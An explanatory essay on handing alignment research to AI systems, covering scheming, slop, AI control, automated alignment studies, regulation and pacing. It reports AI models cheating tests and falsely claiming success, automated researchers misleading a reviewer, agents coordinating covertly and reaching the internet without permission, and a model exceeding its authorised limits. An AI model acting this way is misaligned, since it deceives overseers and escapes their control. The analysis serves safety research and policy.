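If a new paradigm makes many of today's alignment methods useless, someone will have to replace them, perhaps within months. The hope is to give most of that work to AI. Developers would first make an AGI trustworthy enough to do alignment research. Thousands of copies would then work out how to make the new learning method safe before any company used it to train a system far more capable than people. OpenAI announced a version of this plan in 2023. Lermen recounts that the company wanted "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that it could scale up with vast amounts of computing.

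### Carlsmith's conditions

In the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that people should aim for this first because it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it might be possible even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves. Companies already think this way about making AI more capable, since hardly anyone expects human engineers to reach superintelligence without AIs helping with the research.

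An alignment MVP doesn't have to mean handover, the point at which people entrust AI systems with the research that makes later systems safe. People could let the AI researchers work at full speed, review the results as they came in, and step in when they found a problem. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance if it meets three conditions:

- People can tell good alignment research from bad, even when they can't test it by experiment or check it with formal proofs.
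- The AI researchers aren't scheming, which means secretly working against people to gain power, or people can get safe and excellent research out of them anyway.
- Companies provide enough time, data, computing, staff and effort.

Carlsmith considers failure on any of these conditions worryingly plausible, and he takes the third very seriously. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A company could also have a capable AI alignment researcher but give it too few chips or start using it too late. Carlsmith offers no clever solution to this beyond companies doing the work and making the time.

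Carlsmith thinks the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research might not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they would scheme by default, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, which he says should scare people, developers could use AIs they suspect of scheming, but only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until that work produces something safer.

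### Which research can people check?

The condition about evaluation takes up most of the essay. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a weak model's supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
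| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe |

This distinction depends on how work is judged, so Einstein's theory of relativity counts as normal science because physicists could test it. People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, political argument and predictions about the distant future. Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries most about the conceptual part of alignment research.

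He proposes automating the experimental work first and using a great deal of it to improve how people judge everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory directly, can reach those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debates between AIs help readers find them. Or they could train an AI on easy problems, check how it does on harder ones, and use the result to predict how well it will do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

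People can also judge a piece of work by what they know about its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the detail would prove nothing. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an AI is honestly trying to solve a problem can accept work that would be too risky to accept from an AI with unknown motives.

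A paradigm shift makes this plan harder. Until a system of the new kind exists, claims about how it will behave are mostly conceptual. Researchers can start experiments once they have a weak prototype, but someone still has to judge whether the prototype resembles the much more capable system that will follow.

### Slop

AI control is the study of safety measures that hold up even if an AI deliberately tries to get around them. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that deliberate deception by the first very useful AIs accounts for only a small part of the danger. He thinks the plan is more likely to fail because of slop, work that looks sound on inspection but doesn't solve the problem, and he expects most of the danger to come from it.

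In his account, a company builds an AI that can speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible answer with a serious flaw. The company's alignment team has spent its time on current models and doesn't know what a real solution would look like. It also can't build a superintelligence to test the answer, because a failed test could kill everyone. So the company accepts the answer, lets its systems improve themselves, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

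Obvious precautions may not help. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may find an argument that satisfies the team, which is much easier than finding a solution. An interpretability tool may correctly show that the AI isn't scheming, but the AI could still be mistaken. The AI might also flatter the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. Even if the team finds a good solution, a large organisation might implement a simplified version that fails.

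Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, all at AISI, develop a similar argument in more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They imagine a chain in which agent *N* helps people estimate the probability that agent *N* + 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, people deploy agent *N* + 1, which then helps assess agent *N* + 2. The researchers assume that nobody in the chain is sabotaging anything, and argue that the assessments could still be badly wrong.

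They trace the problem to tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Later research usually exposes and corrects such mistakes in science, but a mistake in alignment might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system.

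Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Current models already oversell their work in ways that people can detect. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

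Even a collection of correct papers can mislead people who combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a company starts with even odds that its new system is scheming, and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to

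1 ÷ 2^10 = 1 to 1,024

or a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers say nothing about scheming. The risk is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

which is about fifty times as high, although nobody has made a mistake in any of the papers. A paradigm shift could easily create such a situation, because much of the evidence would rely on theories that researchers developed for language models.

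Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers can train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. Or they can break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate until their disagreement comes down to a single point. The first approach needs a way to predict what carries over. The second needs a sound method for combining uncertain, related judgements, and existing proposals don't have one.

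### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied under Wentworth's post that it described the main limitations of his approach reasonably well. But he wasn't convinced that control should get less than about 20 per cent of AI safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research is clearly valuable, and that anyone who wants to ignore those possibilities should have to explain why. He also said that his field includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming, and that he supports separate work on getting it from AIs that aren't.

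About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified the crux of their disagreement but hadn't debated it. He expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Shlegeris had admitted that he never justified a numerical estimate of the danger in detail, and Wentworth agreed that he hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's view either.

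The same company could face both honest but sloppy alignment research and deliberate sabotage. An AI that wanted to sabotage the research would have good reason to make its work look like honest slop, so reviewers who can't recognise slop would also miss careful sabotage. Better ways of judging research would help with both problems. Control measures such as monitoring and restricted access would do little about an honest mistake that every reviewer accepts.

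### Does a safe handover already need the solution?

Two alignment researchers argued online about how a new paradigm would affect a handover to AIs. The sceptic thought it extremely obvious that a paradigm shift will invalidate much existing safety work at some point before superintelligence. The optimist thought this much less clear for the period that matters most. In the optimist's view, AIs built with current methods might become good enough to replace people at all intellectual work, and people might then hand over to them before any shift, leaving the AIs to deal with the new paradigm.

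The sceptic thought that the order of events shouldn't matter, because people shouldn't hand over the whole problem in either case. To recognise good research on a future paradigm, people need to understand for themselves which results will still hold after the shift. Otherwise they may accept work that is convincing for current systems but useless for the next ones.

The optimist argued that people wouldn't need to judge that research directly. They could examine the AIs' judgement, taste and reasoning on other subjects, and trust the AIs with alignment if they did well. The AIs might also decide to reduce the danger in some way other than alignment research. The sceptic answered that people who want to avoid disaster from slop can't hand over everything until they have solved the full problem of aligning a superintelligence.

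The optimist then asked whether handing over to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also have to end in disaster. The sceptic thought handing over to aliens would, but handing over to humans would depend on the details. The sceptic argued that a safe handover requires telling slop from good work and making an AI whose more powerful descendants will also stay aligned. Anyone who could do both would already have solved the hard part of aligning a superintelligence.

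The exception for humans weakens the claim that a safe handover always requires a full solution. People regularly leave difficult problems to the next generation without solving them, and this can go well because their successors have similar values and can correct mistakes. This is more reassuring if an AGI that learned from human text is more like a human than an alien.

Carlsmith denies that the plan is circular. Someone can build an AI physicist without doing much physics first, and the same may be true of an AI that does conceptual alignment research. But people can check an AI physicist's predictions in a laboratory, whereas they could check only some of an AI alignment researcher's predictions on prototypes and would have to take the most important ones on trust.

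The two also disagreed about how far current methods could go. The optimist thought that careful, laborious use of them might reduce the risk of a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent, and could imagine arguments for a considerably lower figure. A 25 per cent risk of disaster would still be enormous. Developers might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up machine learning, and could stay with it for safety's sake even if a better paradigm was available. The sceptic thought this very unlikely but conceded that somebody could try. Even the optimist expected AI researchers to find new paradigms eventually, if only because they would do so much research.

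### Ten failures, 28 researchers

In 2026, several teams connected with Anthropic tested whether AI can already do parts of alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) describes an agent that reduced flattery and political bias in language models with very little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

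The broadest test came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI researchers running Claude Opus 4.8 ten common problems to fix:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
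| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Earns a high score without doing what the user wants |
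| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion weights. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, they trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the others. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

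Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each one they calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, although the ordinary average would be 0.57. They threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

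The AI researchers improved all ten scores. Their top methods also worked on an unseen benchmark, and the gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated test designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the improved models did better than the originals in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, and the AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

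Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI researchers could try a method, look at the score and improve it. The winning AI score was also the best of about 150, so some of its advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The tests on unseen material show that the improvements are real, but not how well the human researchers would have done with the same chance to experiment. Experts at leading companies might also have had better ideas, or more time and reason to develop them.

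Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because every AI researcher had first read a survey of papers written by people.

In a smaller experiment that is closer to the plan for successors, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the Petri score, which the main study used as a separate test.

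### Would this work on a new paradigm?

The AI researchers' methods depended heavily on the models they were fixing being language models. About three-quarters of the methods trained a model on its own answers. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods had the model generate honest answers and then learn from them. A system that hasn't learned from human text might have no such answers to train on.

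The research process might carry over better than the methods. If somebody built a small prototype of a new learning system, AI researchers could measure its bad behaviour, try a hundred ways of reducing it and report back within days, faster than any human team could. That speed would be a great help after a shift, as long as people knew what to measure and the prototype was too weak to do serious harm.

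Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers have nothing to work on when a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it. They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict those of the next. That could work well within one family of systems, but past failures are a poor guide to what will go wrong after a paradigm shift. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which a system that keeps learning would normally go through.

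The AI researchers may also be dishonest. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an AI researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a fixed test could expose most tricks in this setting. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents doing research without a score have already produced results that experts rejected.

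The study is good evidence that current AI can do the "number-go-up" part of alignment research. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do the conceptual part, where Wentworth and Carlsmith expect the trouble. Someone still has to work out what a dangerous new kind of system would do and which measurement would reveal it.

### Five years of capability, two of alignment

Even if AI researchers do good alignment work, they may do capability research faster. Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because software can easily score it, which lets developers train AI systems to do it well. Alignment is harder to score because a model can pretend to be honest during a test, but can't fake solving a problem. Alignment researchers also face questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what an AI should do when the people it serves give it conflicting instructions.

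The volume of work would also make it hard for people to check. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers each writing 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one part in 10,000. Other AIs would have to summarise the rest, and people would need some reason to trust the summaries. Finding a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the problems that alignment research is supposed to solve.

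Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise asks how alignment can keep up now that models help to develop their successors. A simple calculation shows how a gap could open. Suppose AI does the easily scored part of any research ten times faster than people and doesn't speed up the rest at all. If *s* is the share of the work that software can score, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

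1 ÷ (s/10 + 1 − s)

The factor is about 5.3 if *s* is 90 per cent for capability research, and about 1.8 if *s* is 50 per cent for alignment research. These shares are invented, but they show how a moderate difference in what software can score produces a large difference in speed.

Capability research runs about five times as fast and alignment research about twice as fast, so one calendar year brings five years of capability progress and two of alignment progress. If each year of capability progress creates a year of new alignment work, the company ends the year three years behind. If capability research then stopped, alignment researchers working at double speed would need another 18 months to catch up. More AI copies wouldn't solve this, because even if they instantly did the half of alignment research that can be scored, the other half would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

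Some considerations favor alignment research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so a chip shortage might slow capability research more. AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests is also bad at capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to learn how to judge AI's work. But better ways of getting honest research out of AI would speed up both fields. When a commenter raised this objection, Shlegeris replied that it applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options. He still considered making AI both safer and more useful a good bet.

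Mistakes in safety research can also be harder to recover from than mistakes in capability research. A company that runs a flawed capability experiment wastes some computing time and tries again, but a flawed safety assessment might leave nobody able to try again.

### A chain of five generations

The plan may have to succeed several times. Wentworth points out that if several generations of AI lie between the first AGI and superintelligence, each has to be safe and also has to help solve the alignment of the next. Suppose there are five generations, and each passes on good aims with probability 0.95. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them later, the whole chain holds with probability

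0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

so a plan that works 19 times out of 20 at each step fails nearly a quarter of the time. For the chain as a whole to hold with probability 0.95, each step would need a success rate of about 99 per cent.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 0.95 | 0.77 |
| The same, but people catch and repair half of all failures in time | 0.88 |
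| All five steps succeed or fail together, for one shared reason | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.95 and one paradigm shift at 0.6 | 0.49 |

The last row matters most for the two-stage scenario. Four of the steps might be small enough for each generation to understand the next quite well. If one step introduces a different way of learning, its chance of success largely determines the outcome. Even if the other four steps were perfect, the chain would hold with a probability of only 0.6, the value assumed for that step. This value is only an example because nobody has data from which to estimate it.

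Correcting errors later could help more, because one generation's failure would then not have to end the chain. But in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation also helps write the next one's safety assessment. A generation with a hidden flaw might pass it on to its successor and also give that successor a favourable assessment. People would be least likely to notice this at a late stage, when AI was doing most of the checking. Slowing development at the paradigm shift would give them more time to look for such errors.

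## Warning, spread and slowing the change

People can slow development at a paradigm shift only if they notice the shift in time and can influence whoever is making it. Byrnes doubts they could do either. Greenblatt expects a year or more of expensive, imperfect systems that many people would notice.

### How sudden would it be?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm will take at most two years to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence, and that this might happen within a single training run. He doubts that the developers would release anything before then. If the system is cheap to train, they wouldn't need customers to pay for the chips, and engineers would gain more by improving it than by turning it into a product. Some developers might also hold back for safety reasons or to study the system first. Until superintelligence arrives, he expects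 the work to get about as much attention as probabilistic programming, a specialised way of building statistical models that has a few enthusiasts.

Greenblatt replied that people build a poor version of a technology before they build a good one. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a small team, with the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group had powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were more likely. He gave a 10 per cent chance that, before AI research is fully automated, a sudden advance would bring at least two years' worth of progress, and about a 20 per cent chance that this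 would happen at some point before extreme superintelligence.

He also counts the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for his view, because people who expected a sudden leap had not predicted that investment. The investment is weak evidence against Byrnes, who can accept everything that has happened with language models and still expect the next paradigm to behave differently.

Byrnes asks what could hold a promising new system back for long. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency, since the early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, closing that gap would take

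ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

If automated researchers worked ten times faster, it would take seven and a half months. So even if Greenblatt is right that the first version would be poor, the two-stage scenario could leave people much less time to react than he expects.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on training compute because it is easy to measure and a developer knows it in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the developer. The table compares this threshold with two guesses about a more brain-like system. The costs use a 2025 price given by one of Byrnes's readers.

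| Training run | Operations | Share of the EU threshold | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 1 | $6.7 million |
| A human lifetime of thought | 3 × 10^23 | 1/33 | $200,000 |
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 1/500 | $13,000 |

A threshold low enough to include Byrnes's system would also cover a lot of harmless university research. It would be hard to enforce if, as Byrnes expects, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. The European Commission can extend the extra duties to a smaller model if it considers the model capable enough, but it would first have to know that the model exists.

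The threshold works better if Greenblatt is right. A first version that needs a thousand times a human lifetime of computation would take 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the EU's figure. At the present rate of algorithmic progress, regulators would have about three years to replace the rule before more efficient versions fell below the threshold. At ten times that rate, they would have less than four months.

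In the two-stage scenario they may get an earlier opportunity, because the search for the new paradigm needs a lot of computing even if the result does not. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a day of a human researcher's work takes an AI about 500,000. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of

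10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A workforce of that size needs large data centres, which governments can find. Watching data centres would therefore help before the discovery, and much less afterwards.

### Rules that don't depend on compute

A government could instead regulate any company whose AI systems are good enough at AI research, however little its latest training run cost. Chan and colleagues suggest this for companies that are at the frontier of automated research or whose systems exceed a set level of ability. The companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve and where they let AI influence important decisions. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

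Such rules would have to cover systems that a company never sells. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the EU's AI Act highlights automated AI research as a key concern. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those in the EU, California and New York, either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. A company could comply with all of them and still give little warning of a new paradigm.

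Governments could also require companies to run automated researchers on isolated networks, or give officials a way to stop a particular experiment in a data centre. Isolation has to be physical to be of much use. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately set up a message board, used it to coordinate, and got onto the internet without permission.

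Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft American bill that would have independent verifiers examine AI developers. The draft didn't require companies to follow the verifiers' advice, although a congressional aide said the version to be introduced would. The bill would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while allowing laws on their deployment. If Byrnes is right that the dangerous system will never be deployed, the bill would suspend the kind of state law that could apply to it.

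None of this would affect a small group of people working without automated researchers. Byrnes sees no realistic way to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code. He mentions that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, but the restriction failed to stop its spread and the courts struck it down as unconstitutional.

### How far would a discovery spread?

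The number of groups that could use a new method depends on how long its inventors keep it secret. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A new learning algorithm might spread faster if its description fit in a short document and training with it took little compute.

The search is already spreading beyond the largest companies. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Another, Discovery Loop, has money and computing power from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI architectures first.

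Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown could work only if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and used its lead for testing. He expects this would gain months at best. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a company or state with sole access to a superintelligence could overpower every institution meant to restrain it. Chan and colleagues suggest that wider access could help preserve those restraints. But if Byrnes is right about alignment, wider access would also let more groups build a system nobody can control.

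### Pacing automated research

Pacing means controlling how quickly companies let AI take over and accelerate AI research. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement on it called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate pause. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

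In September, Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries.

Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Clark as well as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, give more detail. They suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, or let a company continue only if it meets safety conditions. The paper includes new paradigms among the software advances that could cause an intelligence explosion, so its proposals would cover a paradigm that automated researchers discovered. But the company employees signed the paper in a personal capacity, as InfoCom's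 *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports, so the proposals don't commit their employers to anything.

A simple model in the paper, similar to Eth and Davidson's, shows why the tools would have to exist beforehand. Once AI does all the research, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Based on estimates of r from three areas of AI research, each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

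4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The first three doublings take ten and a half of the 17 months and leave progress only about 2.25 times as fast as at the start. A government that waited until AI progress had clearly doubled in speed would have used more than half of the 17 months. Shortages of chips or experiments would give it more time.

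Competition is the most serious obstacle to slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer to slow down together. An agreement solves this only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, argues that companies would have to share information about their development for any slowdown to work, and that tools would be needed to verify what they say and do. He sees many parallels with nuclear arms control. Inspectors can find and count large data centres, much like missile silos, but an algorithm is much easier to hide.

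Pacing could also go wrong if a government used it to slow every company except a favourite. A limit on capabilities also needs a reliable measure of capabilities, which may not exist for a system that learns in a new way. Even so, pacing suits the two-stage scenario well, because the search for the new paradigm would happen mainly in companies that governments already know about. It would do little to slow the small group that Byrnes has in mind.

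### Safety cases before training

Developers usually make their main case for a model's safety just before its release. If a system could be dangerous during training or internal use, they would have to make that case before training began. A regulator or an independent reviewer could then refuse to allow the training run. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a weaker version of this rule. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

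This approach shifts the burden of proof from overseers to the developer, who must prove that the run is safe. Its weakness is that nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. A developer training a slightly larger language model can use evidence from earlier ones, but the case for a new paradigm would rest mostly on theory. Bowkis and colleagues show that theory can make a collection of papers look far stronger than it is.

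Training in stages would supply some evidence. A developer could run the new method at a thousandth of the planned size, then a hundredth, then a tenth. Before each stage it would predict how the system will behave, and it would stop if the prediction failed. The three smaller runs would add

0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.111

or about 11 per cent to the computing cost. They would add more to the schedule, especially if reviewers studied each result properly. The method would still miss an ability or a motive that appears only at full size.

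A system that learns continually never finishes training, so reviewers would need to ask for a new case whenever the developer gave it substantially more computing power, wider access or a different kind of experience. The rule must also define which training runs it covers. If it uses a compute threshold, it misses systems trained with little compute, as the EU's threshold does.

### Keeping to systems people can inspect

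Developers could also agree not to use designs whose reasoning or behaviour people can't check. OpenAI did this in a small way when it limited the looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning readable.

The cost of doing without a design depends on how much better it is. If looped transformers need 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, a company that avoids them needs between two and ten times as much as its competitors. Since effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the company falls behind by

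log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.3 years to log₁₀(10) = 1 year

or between about four months and a year. A company with a comfortable lead might accept that. A new paradigm with a thousandfold advantage would put anyone who refused it three years behind, and no company is likely to choose that while its competitors are free to use the method.

Some alignment researchers therefore doubt that anyone can steer the field towards a safer but weaker kind of AI. In one online discussion, a sceptic pointed out that plastic billiard balls saved elephants because plastic was cheaper than ivory. The sceptic was less impressed by solar power, which still supplies a small share of the world's energy despite years of support. Another participant thought policy had worked well for solar power, and that solar power and batteries would eventually replace much of the world's fossil fuel. Both could agree that the safer product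 needs either a commercial advantage or a law restricting its rival.

Byrnes also worries that a campaign against language models could end up helping researchers who want to replace them with something more dangerous. These researchers often describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. To avoid helping them, a rule could set a minimum result on oversight tests instead of naming an approved architecture. Any new design would then have to pass before a company could scale it up.

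### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster, of Meta's FAIR laboratory, argue that AI companies should develop AI that does research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, and stop trying to remove people from the process. Developers would create benchmarks and training data for this kind of collaboration. They reason that AI became much better at coding once companies trained it specifically for that, so the same approach could make it a better research partner.

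Weston and Foerster claim that this would find the next paradigm faster than fully autonomous AI, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things. It would also be safer, since people could change the direction of the research at every step. They would then partly understand a new paradigm from the start, which would help them recognise bad safety research about it.

The paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches, and its claim about speed will probably become less true as AI improves. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do nine of them a hundred times faster while people still need one. The project then takes

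1 + 9/100 = 1.09 days

which is about nine times faster than before. If AI did the last day's work at the same speed, the project would be a hundred times faster. Keeping people involved would act as a speed limit, and a company under pressure would be tempted to leave them out.

Weston and Foerster accept that successful co-improvement would still lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement is therefore a way to manage the approach to handover, and people would still have to decide whether to go further. They also favour publishing research openly unless there is a reason to restrict it. Open publication would let more people check a new paradigm, but it would also help more people build one.

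### What developers had done by October 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Its *Path to Astra* reports that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that a wider pause in September also covered evaluations and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

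These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work at short notice, even in a race. But each company acted alone, after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself when to resume. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

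By early October, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI had said it would do the same, and both had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. As reported, neither the promises nor the accord requires a company to stop or notify anyone when it finds a new way for AI to learn. The closest thing to such a requirement is OpenAI's promise to limit further losses of monitorability. A paradigm shift that made reasoning unreadable would probably exceed that limit, but a system that learned entirely from its own experience might stay within it if it still wrote out its reasoning.

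### Signs that the second stage has begun

No single measurement would settle whether AI systems had begun to find and use a new paradigm. The table lists developments that would be evidence that they had, with a more ordinary explanation for each.

| Sign | Who could see it first | More ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency doubles in less and less time, with no extra growth in chips or staff | The company | A few large gains from better data or faster code |
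| A method proposed by AI beats the standard recipe by more at each larger budget | The company, or any laboratory that repeats the test | A poorly tuned standard recipe, or an idea from a human paper |
| AI chooses the largest training runs, and people approve nearly all of its choices | Auditors inside the company | The choices are routine |
| A company keeps its best model for internal research and moves chips away from customers | Data centre operators and customers | Safety concerns, or a shortage of chips |
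| A system trained on little human text picks up language or learns a new job within weeks | Readers of research papers | A narrow task, or human data hidden in the training material |
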